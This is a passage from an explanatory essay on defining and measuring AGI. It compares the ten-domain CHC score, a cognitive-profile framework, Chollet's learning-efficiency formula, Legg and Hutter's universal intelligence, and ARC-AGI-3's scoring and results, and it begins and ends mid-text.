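| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The biggest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so it scored zero in vision and hearing and lost points on the memory and speed tests that use pictures or recordings. GPT-5 could process both, but not always well or quickly.

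These scores are for models that are now well out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% does not describe the state of AI today, and later models may not have the same gaps.

GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories drew the most attention. The model could remember what a user had told it earlier in the same conversation, but its training was over, so it could not learn anything lasting from what the user said. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought that ordinary engineering would probably close every other gap, but that this one needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. It would take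 a new test to show whether memory has improved enough since then to earn any points.

The definition doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from becoming obsolete when models have memorized a popular benchmark. To guard against memorized answers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar ones. Because the tests aren't fixed, two graders can produce different totals for the same system.

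Critics objected most to adding up the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing memories gets nine points toward AGI, although it forgets everything between sessions. He also criticizes testing each system only once. Fourati averaged the scores in a way that penalizes uneven results, and GPT-5's score fell from his starting figure of 58% to 24%.

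Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded much of this in the original paper. They warn that a system could score 90% overall while having a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. The criticism also matters less for AGI itself than for progress toward it, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100%. But it applies to any lower threshold. A system that was perfect at everything else could reach 95%, the figure in Khoja's forecast, with only half the points for storing memories.

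A more awkward problem is that the definition compares AI with a well-educated adult but has no results from actual adults on the same tests. Burnell and colleagues include it among existing efforts that lack solid comparisons with human performance. A full score represents someone "highly proficient" in all the areas tested, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus, and some can't tell which of two notes is higher. Nobody knows whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 75%, so nobody knows how far below a typical graduate a score of 57% is.

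Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for breadth, because its structure comes from earlier psychology and a company can't quietly drop a domain in which its model is weak. But the weights and adapted tests come from AI researchers, and the century of evidence behind the theory doesn't cover them. Aguilera Briones also finds that the definition leaves open the important question of whether a system qualifies if it does everything well when prompted but never starts anything on its own.

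### A profile instead of a score

Burnell and colleagues built the human comparison into their 2026 framework from the start. They drew on evidence beyond test scores, including brain imaging and studies of patients. Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions include planning and holding back a first impulse. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For example, understanding why a friend has gone quiet takes perception, memory and reasoning.

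This list overlaps with the ten CHC domains, but it has separate entries for attention, metacognition and social cognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues test only as parts of other domains or not at all. Mathematics has no entry of its own. Neither does speed, which is to be measured alongside each faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The choice of list can therefore affect a verdict. A system that was excellent at mathematics but poor at social cognition would do better on the 2025 list than on the 2026 one.

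The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, the evaluators give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, they calculate the share of people the system beats on each faculty and plot these results as a profile, showing the uncertainty in each.

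Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary systems. The first scores below the human median on at least one faculty, so it will probably struggle in some real situations. The second scores above the median on all ten faculties and should do well in many real situations. The third scores at the 99th percentile on all ten and can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

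The framework doesn't define any of these profiles as the point at which AGI begins, so anyone using it for a contract or a forecast would have to add a pass mark. The obvious choice is a score above the median on all ten faculties.

Requiring a system to score above the human median on all ten faculties is stricter than it sounds. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above it on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, a fairly strong link, about one person in eleven would qualify. A system could therefore fail this test and still have a better all-round profile than most people in the sample.

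When the framework came out, many of the tests it needs did not exist. Researchers had good benchmarks for problem solving and some kinds of perception, but few for metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition, and many of the better benchmarks were public instead of held out. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest, run with the data-science platform Kaggle, to build tests for those four faculties and executive functions. According to one entrant's *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the premise is that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a high score doesn't show whether a model has solved a new problem or recognized an old one. The entries are tests, so even a very good one would not establish whether any model is AGI. A complete profile also needs tests of the other five faculties and results from people, and no such profile of a real system seems to have appeared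 yet.

### What each framework would need to see

| | Levels of AGI (2023) | Ten-domain score (2025) | Cognitive profile (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result needed for "yes" | 50th percentile on most mental tasks, for Competent AGI | Full marks in all ten domains | No pass mark; above the median on all ten faculties would be one choice |
| Compared with | Adults who have the skill in question | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Adults who have finished at least upper secondary school |
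| Workarounds | Count | Hide a weakness | Count if built into the system |
| Main thing missing | A list of tasks and a pass mark | Results from people | A pass mark and tests for several faculties |

Most people would probably fail all three. For the levels, this is because they compare a system with people skilled at each task, and nobody matches the average practitioner in most skills, even if they are an average translator or tax adviser. "Human-level" in these frameworks therefore means having a broader range of abilities than any one person. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to describing an individual, since they explicitly don't require the combined knowledge of all educated people, but the individual they describe has no weak subjects.

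An AI assistant might beat most professionals at any mental task it can finish within one conversation, but then forget the conversation. Under the levels defined by Morris and colleagues, it might be a Competent AGI, because it does well at most tasks. But they also call learning new skills essential to generality, without specifying how long the learning has to last. Under the ten-domain definition, the assistant would score at most 90% and would not be AGI. Its cognitive profile would show a serious weakness in memory and probably another in learning.

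Now suppose its developer adds a notebook. The assistant writes down the main points of each conversation and searches the notes before it answers. It can now repeat an address the user mentioned that morning. Morris and colleagues consider the method irrelevant. Burnell and colleagues would test the assistant and its notebook as one system, though they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

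Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions." One example is feeding a model a huge amount of text because it can't remember, and another is letting it search for facts because its own recall is unreliable. They argue that the first is expensive and breaks down on work that takes weeks, and that looking up facts is no substitute for learning from experience. But most of their sample questions about memory test only whether the model gives the right answer, which it could find in saved notes. Graders could therefore disagree about whether a model that used notes should get the points.

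Their practical objection seems the better one to build into a definition. If a notebook fails after three weeks because the notes have become too long to search well, a three-week test will reveal it. If it still works after three months, the system seems to lack nothing that a user would notice. A definition could then set the length of time and the amount to remember, and leave the method to the developer.

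### Whether human tests fit machines

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to go together. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at puzzles. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that this pattern comes from a general ability, *g*, which the name AGI echoes. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people's scores on a set of tests. Researchers still dispute whether *g* is a real capacity of the brain or only a convenient summary of the scores.

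Krakauer found the same pattern in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Models that did well on one of eight common benchmarks usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect). On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, a single factor accounted for 90% of the differences among 19 models. He cites an earlier study of 591 models, by Ilić and Gignac, that put the figure at 66%. By this measure, abilities are correlated at least as strongly in language models as in people.

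But they may do so for different reasons. A well-funded school can get better results in both music and physics without either subject helping the other, and an AI company with more computing power can likewise raise all of a model's scores at once. Newer models also do better than older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still high, but the models also learned from much of the same text, and their developers often worked toward the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores were better evidence of achievement, meaning what a model has learned, than of intelligence.

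The pattern may also be weakening. On four of the benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. The later figure is based on only four models, so it could easily be due to chance. Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative once he removed the general factor, and he takes this as a sign of hidden specialization. The calculation itself explains much of this result, because removing what five scores have in common forces some of the remainders up and others down. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found.

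None of these studies could have detected the most important gaps. The benchmarks in the five-part set all consist of written questions, and none tests whether a model can remember something from several days earlier. Adding a memory test might not have helped. A correlation shows whether models that are better at one thing are also better at another, which can't be measured if every model scores zero on memory. Studies can therefore find a strong general factor even when every model lacks the same ability.

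In 2025, for example, GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. A human mathematician who couldn't remember anything from the previous day would be seriously ill. An employer interviewing a human mathematician can safely assume that the candidate remembers yesterday and has many other abilities that never come up in the interview, but has to check for these abilities in a machine.

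Tests designed for people can also measure the wrong thing when a machine takes them. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common IQ test, people look at a grid of patterns and choose the piece that completes it. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles were described in writing instead of shown as pictures, and then did better than most people. Adults with normal eyesight see the shapes easily, so their mistakes come from reasoning. A psychologist who interpreted the models' scores on the pictures the same way would have wrongly diagnosed poor reasoning, because the models' main difficulty was seeing the shapes.

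Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before relying on them. Giving a model the same puzzle in words and in pictures is an easy way to check. The problem doesn't rule out a standard based on human abilities, because the things people can do are still reasonable things to test. But evidence that CHC theory describes human minds well isn't evidence that a machine that does well on a sample from each domain can do everything else in it.

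Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some human faculties don't matter in machines, and that machines will have others that people lack. If AGI is defined as matching people, extra faculties don't affect whether a system qualifies, but requiring a faculty that doesn't matter can disqualify a system for a trivial reason. One of the 100 points in the ten-domain score is for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. A system that could do everything else a well-educated adult can do, but controlled its computer only by typed commands, would score 99% and fall short of AGI.

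## Choosing a standard based on learning new skills

A standard based on learning compares how much practice an AI system and a person need to become good at something neither has done before. Under this standard, a model that could already do the work of every profession would not be AGI if it needed a million examples to learn a new card game. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed the best-known version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well AI learns.

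### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task without making it better at learning, for example by building in knowledge of the task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using methods that engineers had written for chess, and the program was useless for anything except similar board games.

The other way is to add training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge table of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and looks up the closest match to the current screen. With enough entries, it could master any game for which its developer can generate unlimited examples. It would still fail in a situation unlike any in the table, and the entries for one game wouldn't help it play another.

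Skill is better evidence of a general ability to learn in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, probably with abilities that would have worked for other subjects too. We can't assume this about a chess program, because its engineers may have done most of the learning.

Chollet does not object to measuring skill when skill is all that someone wants. A company that needs software to read invoices has little reason to care how the software acquired that ability. His argument concerns systems meant to handle situations their developers did not foresee, which is what most people expect of a "general" intelligence.

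### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a chosen range of tasks. For a single task, his formula in simplified form is:

> intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over all the tasks in the range, gives more weight to tasks that people value more, and lowers the result if the system only sometimes learns a task. Skill is the system's score on a task after training. Chollet measures each of the other three quantities as a fraction of the length of the shortest possible computer program that does the task well enough.

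- **Priors** are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts on the task. They equal the share of the shortest program that this knowledge already supplies. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a system learning chess loses almost nothing by knowing French.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that is new to the system during training. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from ten lessons, ninety repetitions add nothing to its total. If a slow learner is still picking things up in the hundredth lesson, all hundred count.
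- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the final test goes beyond the training. It equals the share of the shortest program that would still be missing if one already had the system's built-in knowledge and the simplest program that handled every training example perfectly. It is zero if the test contains nothing new.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game, and the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. Both end up winning 90% of their games on boards they have never seen.

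| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 100 bits, or 0.1 | 300 bits, or 0.3 |
| Experience | 400 bits, or 0.4 | 700 bits, or 0.7 |
| Intelligence on this task | 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.45 |

The two systems would do equally well in a tournament, but A scores twice as high because it needed half as much information. If B's developer installs a finished program for playing the game, B still wins 90% of the time, but its score drops to zero because it starts with the solution and nothing in the test is new to it.

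This result makes sense for a measure of learning but is awkward for a definition of AGI. A system with every human skill already built in would score close to zero on all of them, even though it would be very useful to employers. *On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a question-and-answer discussion of Chollet's definition, acknowledges that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the broader everyday idea reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research and allows that others may be valid.

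The range of tasks also matters. Chollet thinks human intelligence is far more specialized than it appears. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He therefore rejects a universal scale and wants to compare AI with people on tasks that matter to people.

### Universal intelligence

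Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter had proposed just such a scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their range is as wide as they could make it. An environment is anything that sends a system observations and rewards in response to its actions, such as a maze, a game of chess or a bet on two coins. Their formula is:

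> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system and μ is an environment. V is the system's expected total reward in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum Σ covers every environment whose behavior a computer could calculate.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a longer formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

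Deep Blue would score badly on this scale. It would get plenty of reward at chess but little anywhere else, and chess is complex enough to have a small weight. A simple program that recorded which actions had led to reward would score better overall, because it could exploit some pattern in almost every environment.

Chollet would also rate Deep Blue low, but because its skill came from its engineers. Suppose they added expert programs for more games, one at a time, until the system had a million. Its universal intelligence would rise with each addition, since Legg and Hutter put no limits on how a system works inside. Its intelligence by Chollet's measure would barely increase, because the engineers would have supplied all the solutions.

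Nobody can calculate a system's universal intelligence exactly. To find an environment's complexity, one could try programs from the shortest upward, but some would run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones will eventually stop. A search may therefore find a short description without establishing that no shorter one exists. There are also infinitely many environments to test. Chollet's formula also depends on finding shortest programs, so both formulas need approximations in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops one for universal intelligence.

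Legg and Hutter accept this limitation because they were writing a definition, not a test. They compare it to randomness, which is still a useful concept even though a statistician can check a sequence of numbers for many patterns but never for all of them. That defense is reasonable, but a contract or a forecast needs a test that someone can carry out.

The weights are a more serious problem for defining *human-level* AI. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. These weights make the simplest environments dominate the total, whether or not they resemble anything people do. A system could raise its score more by improving slightly at trivial guessing games than by learning to run a hospital. Legg and Hutter themselves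 wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning programs.

### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is Chollet's attempt at a practical test. The 2019 version uses puzzles made of colored grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help.

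Developers can train models to do well at such puzzles too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of its test, describes one way to do this. A model invents puzzles of the same type, solves them and checks the solutions, and its developer then trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few of the real puzzles are unfamiliar to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly assumed that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, although the instructions had not mentioned this code or the name of the test.

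ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version on March 25. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The only instructions are in an opening message, which tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. The model has to press keys, observe what changes, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

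The designers tried to prevent outside knowledge from helping. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of real objects, and no conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects don't vanish and that some pursue goals. The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program that could play both was less than half the combined length of a separate program for each. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and they are easier than the private ones that determine official scores.

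A player's score depends on how many actions it takes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule for each level the AI completes:

> level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

The human baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so any thinking a model does between moves does not add to its total.

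If the human baseline is 10 actions and an AI takes 100, the AI is a tenth as efficient, and squaring that gives a score of 1%. Without squaring, it would score 10%, and an AI that took 20 actions would score 50%. The foundation thought unsquared scores gave too much credit for inefficient play.

| AI's actions compared with the baseline | Level score |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 115% (the maximum) |
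| The same | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 11% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |
| 10 times as many | 1% |

The last row does not apply to official runs. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level, so a model that needed ten times as many would score zero on that level.

A game's score is a weighted average in which level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. An AI that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 67%. The total is the average over all games and can't exceed 100%. (The paper's printed formula applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow 132% on a level, but its text and the current rules both say 115%.)

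Because a level can score more than 100%, high scores on some levels can make up for a lower score on another. In a five-level game, an AI that gets the maximum score on the first four levels could use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still get 100% for the game. A perfect score therefore doesn't quite guarantee that the AI matched people on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes it that way.

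### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The next releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The later scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
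| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

The July score for GPT-5.6 is probably too low, since The Decoder reports that Chollet in effect conceded that the test settings had disadvantaged OpenAI's model. Astra's score also depended on the harness, dropping from 99.9% to 62.7% with the standard one.

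By the fall, the best models scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate them, though it still separated them from weaker models. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, solved 96.5% of the original ARC puzzles but scored only 2.6% on the games, so being good at the puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at the games.

The scoring rule exaggerates how sudden the improvement was, so a jump from 30% to 99.9% in six weeks doesn't mean that models became three times as good at learning. A model that won every level of every game but took three times as many actions as people would score 11%. momom2, a commenter on an internet forum, complains that the metric is close to pass or fail, and the table above supports this.

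The action counts are easier to interpret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with the more helpful harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people did, although ARC Prize had expected even a winning AI to need far more exploration than a person. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned.

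Smaller teams have also improved, in a separate contest the foundation runs for programs written specifically for the games. Tufa Labs won a preview of the contest in August 2025 with 12.6%, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same team won this year's contest with 72.6%. These scores are weaker evidence of general learning than those of ordinary commercial models, because part of the skill comes from the people who wrote the programs.

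A successor is still at an early stage. In September the foundation was considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and whether it can innovate without being given a goal. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already includes design sketches for an "ARC-AGI-4" on open-ended innovation.

### Whether saturation means AGI

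When ARC Prize launched the games, it warned that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this when Astra nearly achieved one. But this is harder to reconcile with its earlier statements. An introduction to the test on ARC Prize's website says AGI will have arrived once an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". Astra exceeded human learning efficiency in these games.

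The two positions are compatible under the foundation's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. The games cover a small part of that range. Their rules never change, the same move always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. By contrast, someone learning to calm frightened patients can't take back what they said, and may never find out which of their remarks helped.

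This defense leaves the definition with no fixed point at which AI counts as AGI. The foundation describes the gap between AI and AGI as a moving target and builds a new test when models catch up with the old one. That is a good way to direct research, but a contract or a forecast needs a fixed set of tasks, as with Epoch's shrinking list.

The score also leaves out part of Chollet's formula, because counting actions measures a system's experience in the game but not the priors it brings from training. The designers tried to keep the relevant priors small by making the games unusual and keeping most of them private. They didn't measure how well this worked, and doing so would be difficult without knowing what a company had trained its model on. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate large numbers of similar games for practice. The official leaderboard is supposed to cover only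 models without such preparation, but no one can tell from a high score alone whether a model had it.

The results are strong evidence that the best models can learn unfamiliar games within one session, using fewer moves than a typical person. In March no leading model could do this. The results are much weaker evidence of how those models would learn a trade, or whether they would remember any of the games the next day.

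### Retention and transfer

ARC-AGI-3 measures only how well a player does the first time it encounters a game. With the standard harness, a model can carry its notes from one level of a game to the next, so it does have to remember and build on what it has learned. But the benchmark doesn't retest it on the same game a week later. The designers also made the games different enough that practice at one should be little help with another. Chollet's formula has a similar limit because he assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each new task with a blank memory, though he notes that the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime.

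A learning standard also has to cover retention, which is keeping a skill over time or after learning something else, and transfer, which is using what was learned on one task to help with another. Researchers study both under the name continual learning. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training on a new task changes weights that an old task depends on, so the network can lose the old skill.

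David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed a widely used way to measure these effects in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). They train a system on several tasks in order and test it on all of them after each round. Here are some invented scores, in percent, for an AI that learns three kinds of office work:

| Tested | Invoices | Expense claims | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
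| Before any training | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| After learning invoices | 90 | 40 | 25 |
| After also learning expense claims | 80 | 85 | 45 |
| After also learning payroll | 60 | 75 | 90 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. For each task except the last, it is the final score minus the score right after the system learned that task, and these differences are then averaged. The invoice score fell from 90 to 60, a change of −30, and the expense claim score fell from 85 to 75, a change of −10. The average is −20 points, so this system forgets a lot. Backward transfer can also be positive, for instance if learning payroll makes the system better at invoices.

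Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the system has not yet practiced. For each task after the first, it is the score just before training on that task minus the score before any training. The score on expense claims had risen from 10 to 40, a gain of 30, and the score on payroll from 20 to 45, a gain of 25. The average is +27.5 points.

The average score at the end is 75%, which doesn't show that the system forgot anything. Backward transfer alone can also mislead, because a system that never learned anything would have nothing to forget and would score zero, which is better than this system's score. A definition should therefore require a minimum skill on each task and limit how much of that skill the system may lose.

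Forward transfer in this form measures only a head start. Earlier learning can also help a system learn faster, which is often more useful. Suppose the system needs 200 practice examples to reach 90% on payroll if it starts from nothing, but only 80 after learning invoices and expense claims. The earlier tasks have saved it 120 examples, or 60% of the practice. Measuring this saving naturally extends Chollet's idea, because it counts how much experience the system needs.

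### What current models keep and reuse

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because of a limit that most deployed models share. Their weights no longer change, so they can keep information from a conversation only in saved notes.

Updating the weights during use is possible but still causes forgetting. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a small model read a passage, write its own study notes and then train on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, an effect called negative backward transfer.

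Notes avoid this problem because writing a new one doesn't erase the old ones. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) gave models a file for saving useful methods as they worked through a series of problems. In one task, the Game of 24, they had to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it found a short program that solved such problems and saved it for reuse. The benefit was large, but the problems were so alike that one program solved nearly all of them. The task therefore didn't test whether a model can recognize when an earlier solution applies to a problem that looks different, as a new employee has to.

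Astra reused its earlier work more flexibly, but only within a single game. In one test, ARC Prize let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and later a way to predict the patrols' movements. But it built a separate set of tools for each game, so this is not evidence that one game helped it with the next.

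Strategies that people design don't always transfer either. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. If the researchers had reported only the game where the harness worked, the result would have looked like a general advance.

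The cluttered chart that Claude Fable 5.1 made for Epoch suggests that a model can learn well in games without learning well from a folder of examples. None of these studies reports forward or backward transfer for a leading current model over weeks of varied work, which is what an employer would most want to know.

A definition based on learning could require testers to measure learning and retention directly. They would give an AI and a group of people the same unfamiliar tasks, some of them related, and count how much practice each needed to reach a set standard. A month later, after the AI and the people had done plenty of other work, testers would repeat the tests without further practice and then add a new task related to one of the old ones. Because people forget too, a fair pass mark would require the AI to retain as much as the median person, and its earlier learning to reduce the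 practice it needed on the new task by as much. The AI could use saved notes or updated weights, as long as it had produced them from its own experience. The rules would have to forbid the developer from training the AI on the test tasks during that month, because otherwise its score could reflect the new training instead of what it had remembered.

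## Setting breadth: which tasks count and how scores combine

A standard may concern paid work, human abilities or learning, but nobody can test a system on everything the standard covers. Testers have to pick a few hundred tasks to represent the rest, then combine the results into a yes or a no. Changing either the tasks or the way the results are combined can change the verdict on the same system.

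### From a phrase to a task set

"Most cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which tasks count. Pollsters solve a similar problem with "most voters" by finding a list of voters, dividing it into groups such as age bands, and drawing at random from each. To do the same for AGI, a tester first needs a population of tasks that someone could in principle list, such as every task US adults did on a computer in 2025.

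Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OS-MAP*, did roughly this for AI agents that operate a computer, with everyday computer use as the population. They started from industry statistics on what people do with their phones, removed categories such as payments, and added office work. They divided the resulting six domains, which include study, entertainment and work, into 45 scenarios and then 416 tasks. An agent counts as narrow if it can handle one scenario, and as general if it can handle several scenarios in most or all domains.

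Even here, more than 60% of the tasks came from an older benchmark. Using whatever data is at hand is called convenience sampling, and the resulting sample may not be representative. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 12.3% of them relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part.

The number of tasks matters too. If a system passes half of 30 randomly chosen tasks, its true pass rate could easily be 18 percentage points higher or lower. With 300 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 6 points. A test with ten groups of 30 can therefore support a fairly precise claim about the overall average, but only a rough one about any single group. Testers can draw the same number of tasks from every group, so that small groups are tested as thoroughly as large ones, and then weight the results by hours or wages.

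Some of the tasks should stay private. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI has published a sixth of GDPval's tasks, while all 480 tasks in APEX-Agents are public. Even a private task can become easier over time. About 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

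Every task set leaves something out, usually physical work, long projects and dealing with people. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labor market and found that the benchmarks largely omitted interpersonal skills, which most jobs require. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills, but they also acknowledge a less obvious limit, that their sample questions are specific to English and not culturally neutral. A claimant should state such limits in the claim. If the longest task took a person a day and no task involved other people, the system has passed a test of short, solitary desk work, which covers much less than "most cognitive tasks".

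### Where the tasks come from

For a claim about jobs, it is natural to start with occupations. The US government's O\*NET database describes the tasks in about a thousand of them, and employment figures can serve as weights. But job titles are a crude way to group tasks. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, point out that compiling a table of figures can be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and that good work means something different in each case. They sorted O\*NET's task descriptions into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis and record-keeping. A tester could sample from these activities instead of from occupations.

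Sampling tasks from occupations misses unpaid work and abilities too ordinary for any job description. Sampling from cognitive abilities covers those ordinary abilities, and a failure on a narrow memory test is easier to diagnose than a bad report. But ten separate tests won't show whether a system can combine abilities, as an office worker does when remembering, planning and reading other people's moods in the same meeting. Burnell and colleagues accept this limitation and want anyone deploying a system to test it on the real workflow as well. Cognitive abilities also have no natural weights, since no statistics office records how many hours people spend using each one.

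A third approach is to use tasks that almost anyone can do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a set of questions only if at least three of four people had solved the original version, typically in about a minute. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the final 544 questions right on a single try. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

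Different tasks were difficult for people and for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models. Testers who rely on their own sense of difficulty will therefore overlook some of a model's worst gaps. But a set of one-minute questions doesn't test hard or lengthy work, so passing it can't establish that a system is AGI. The set works better as a supplement to one of the other two approaches.

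### How the combining rule decides the verdict

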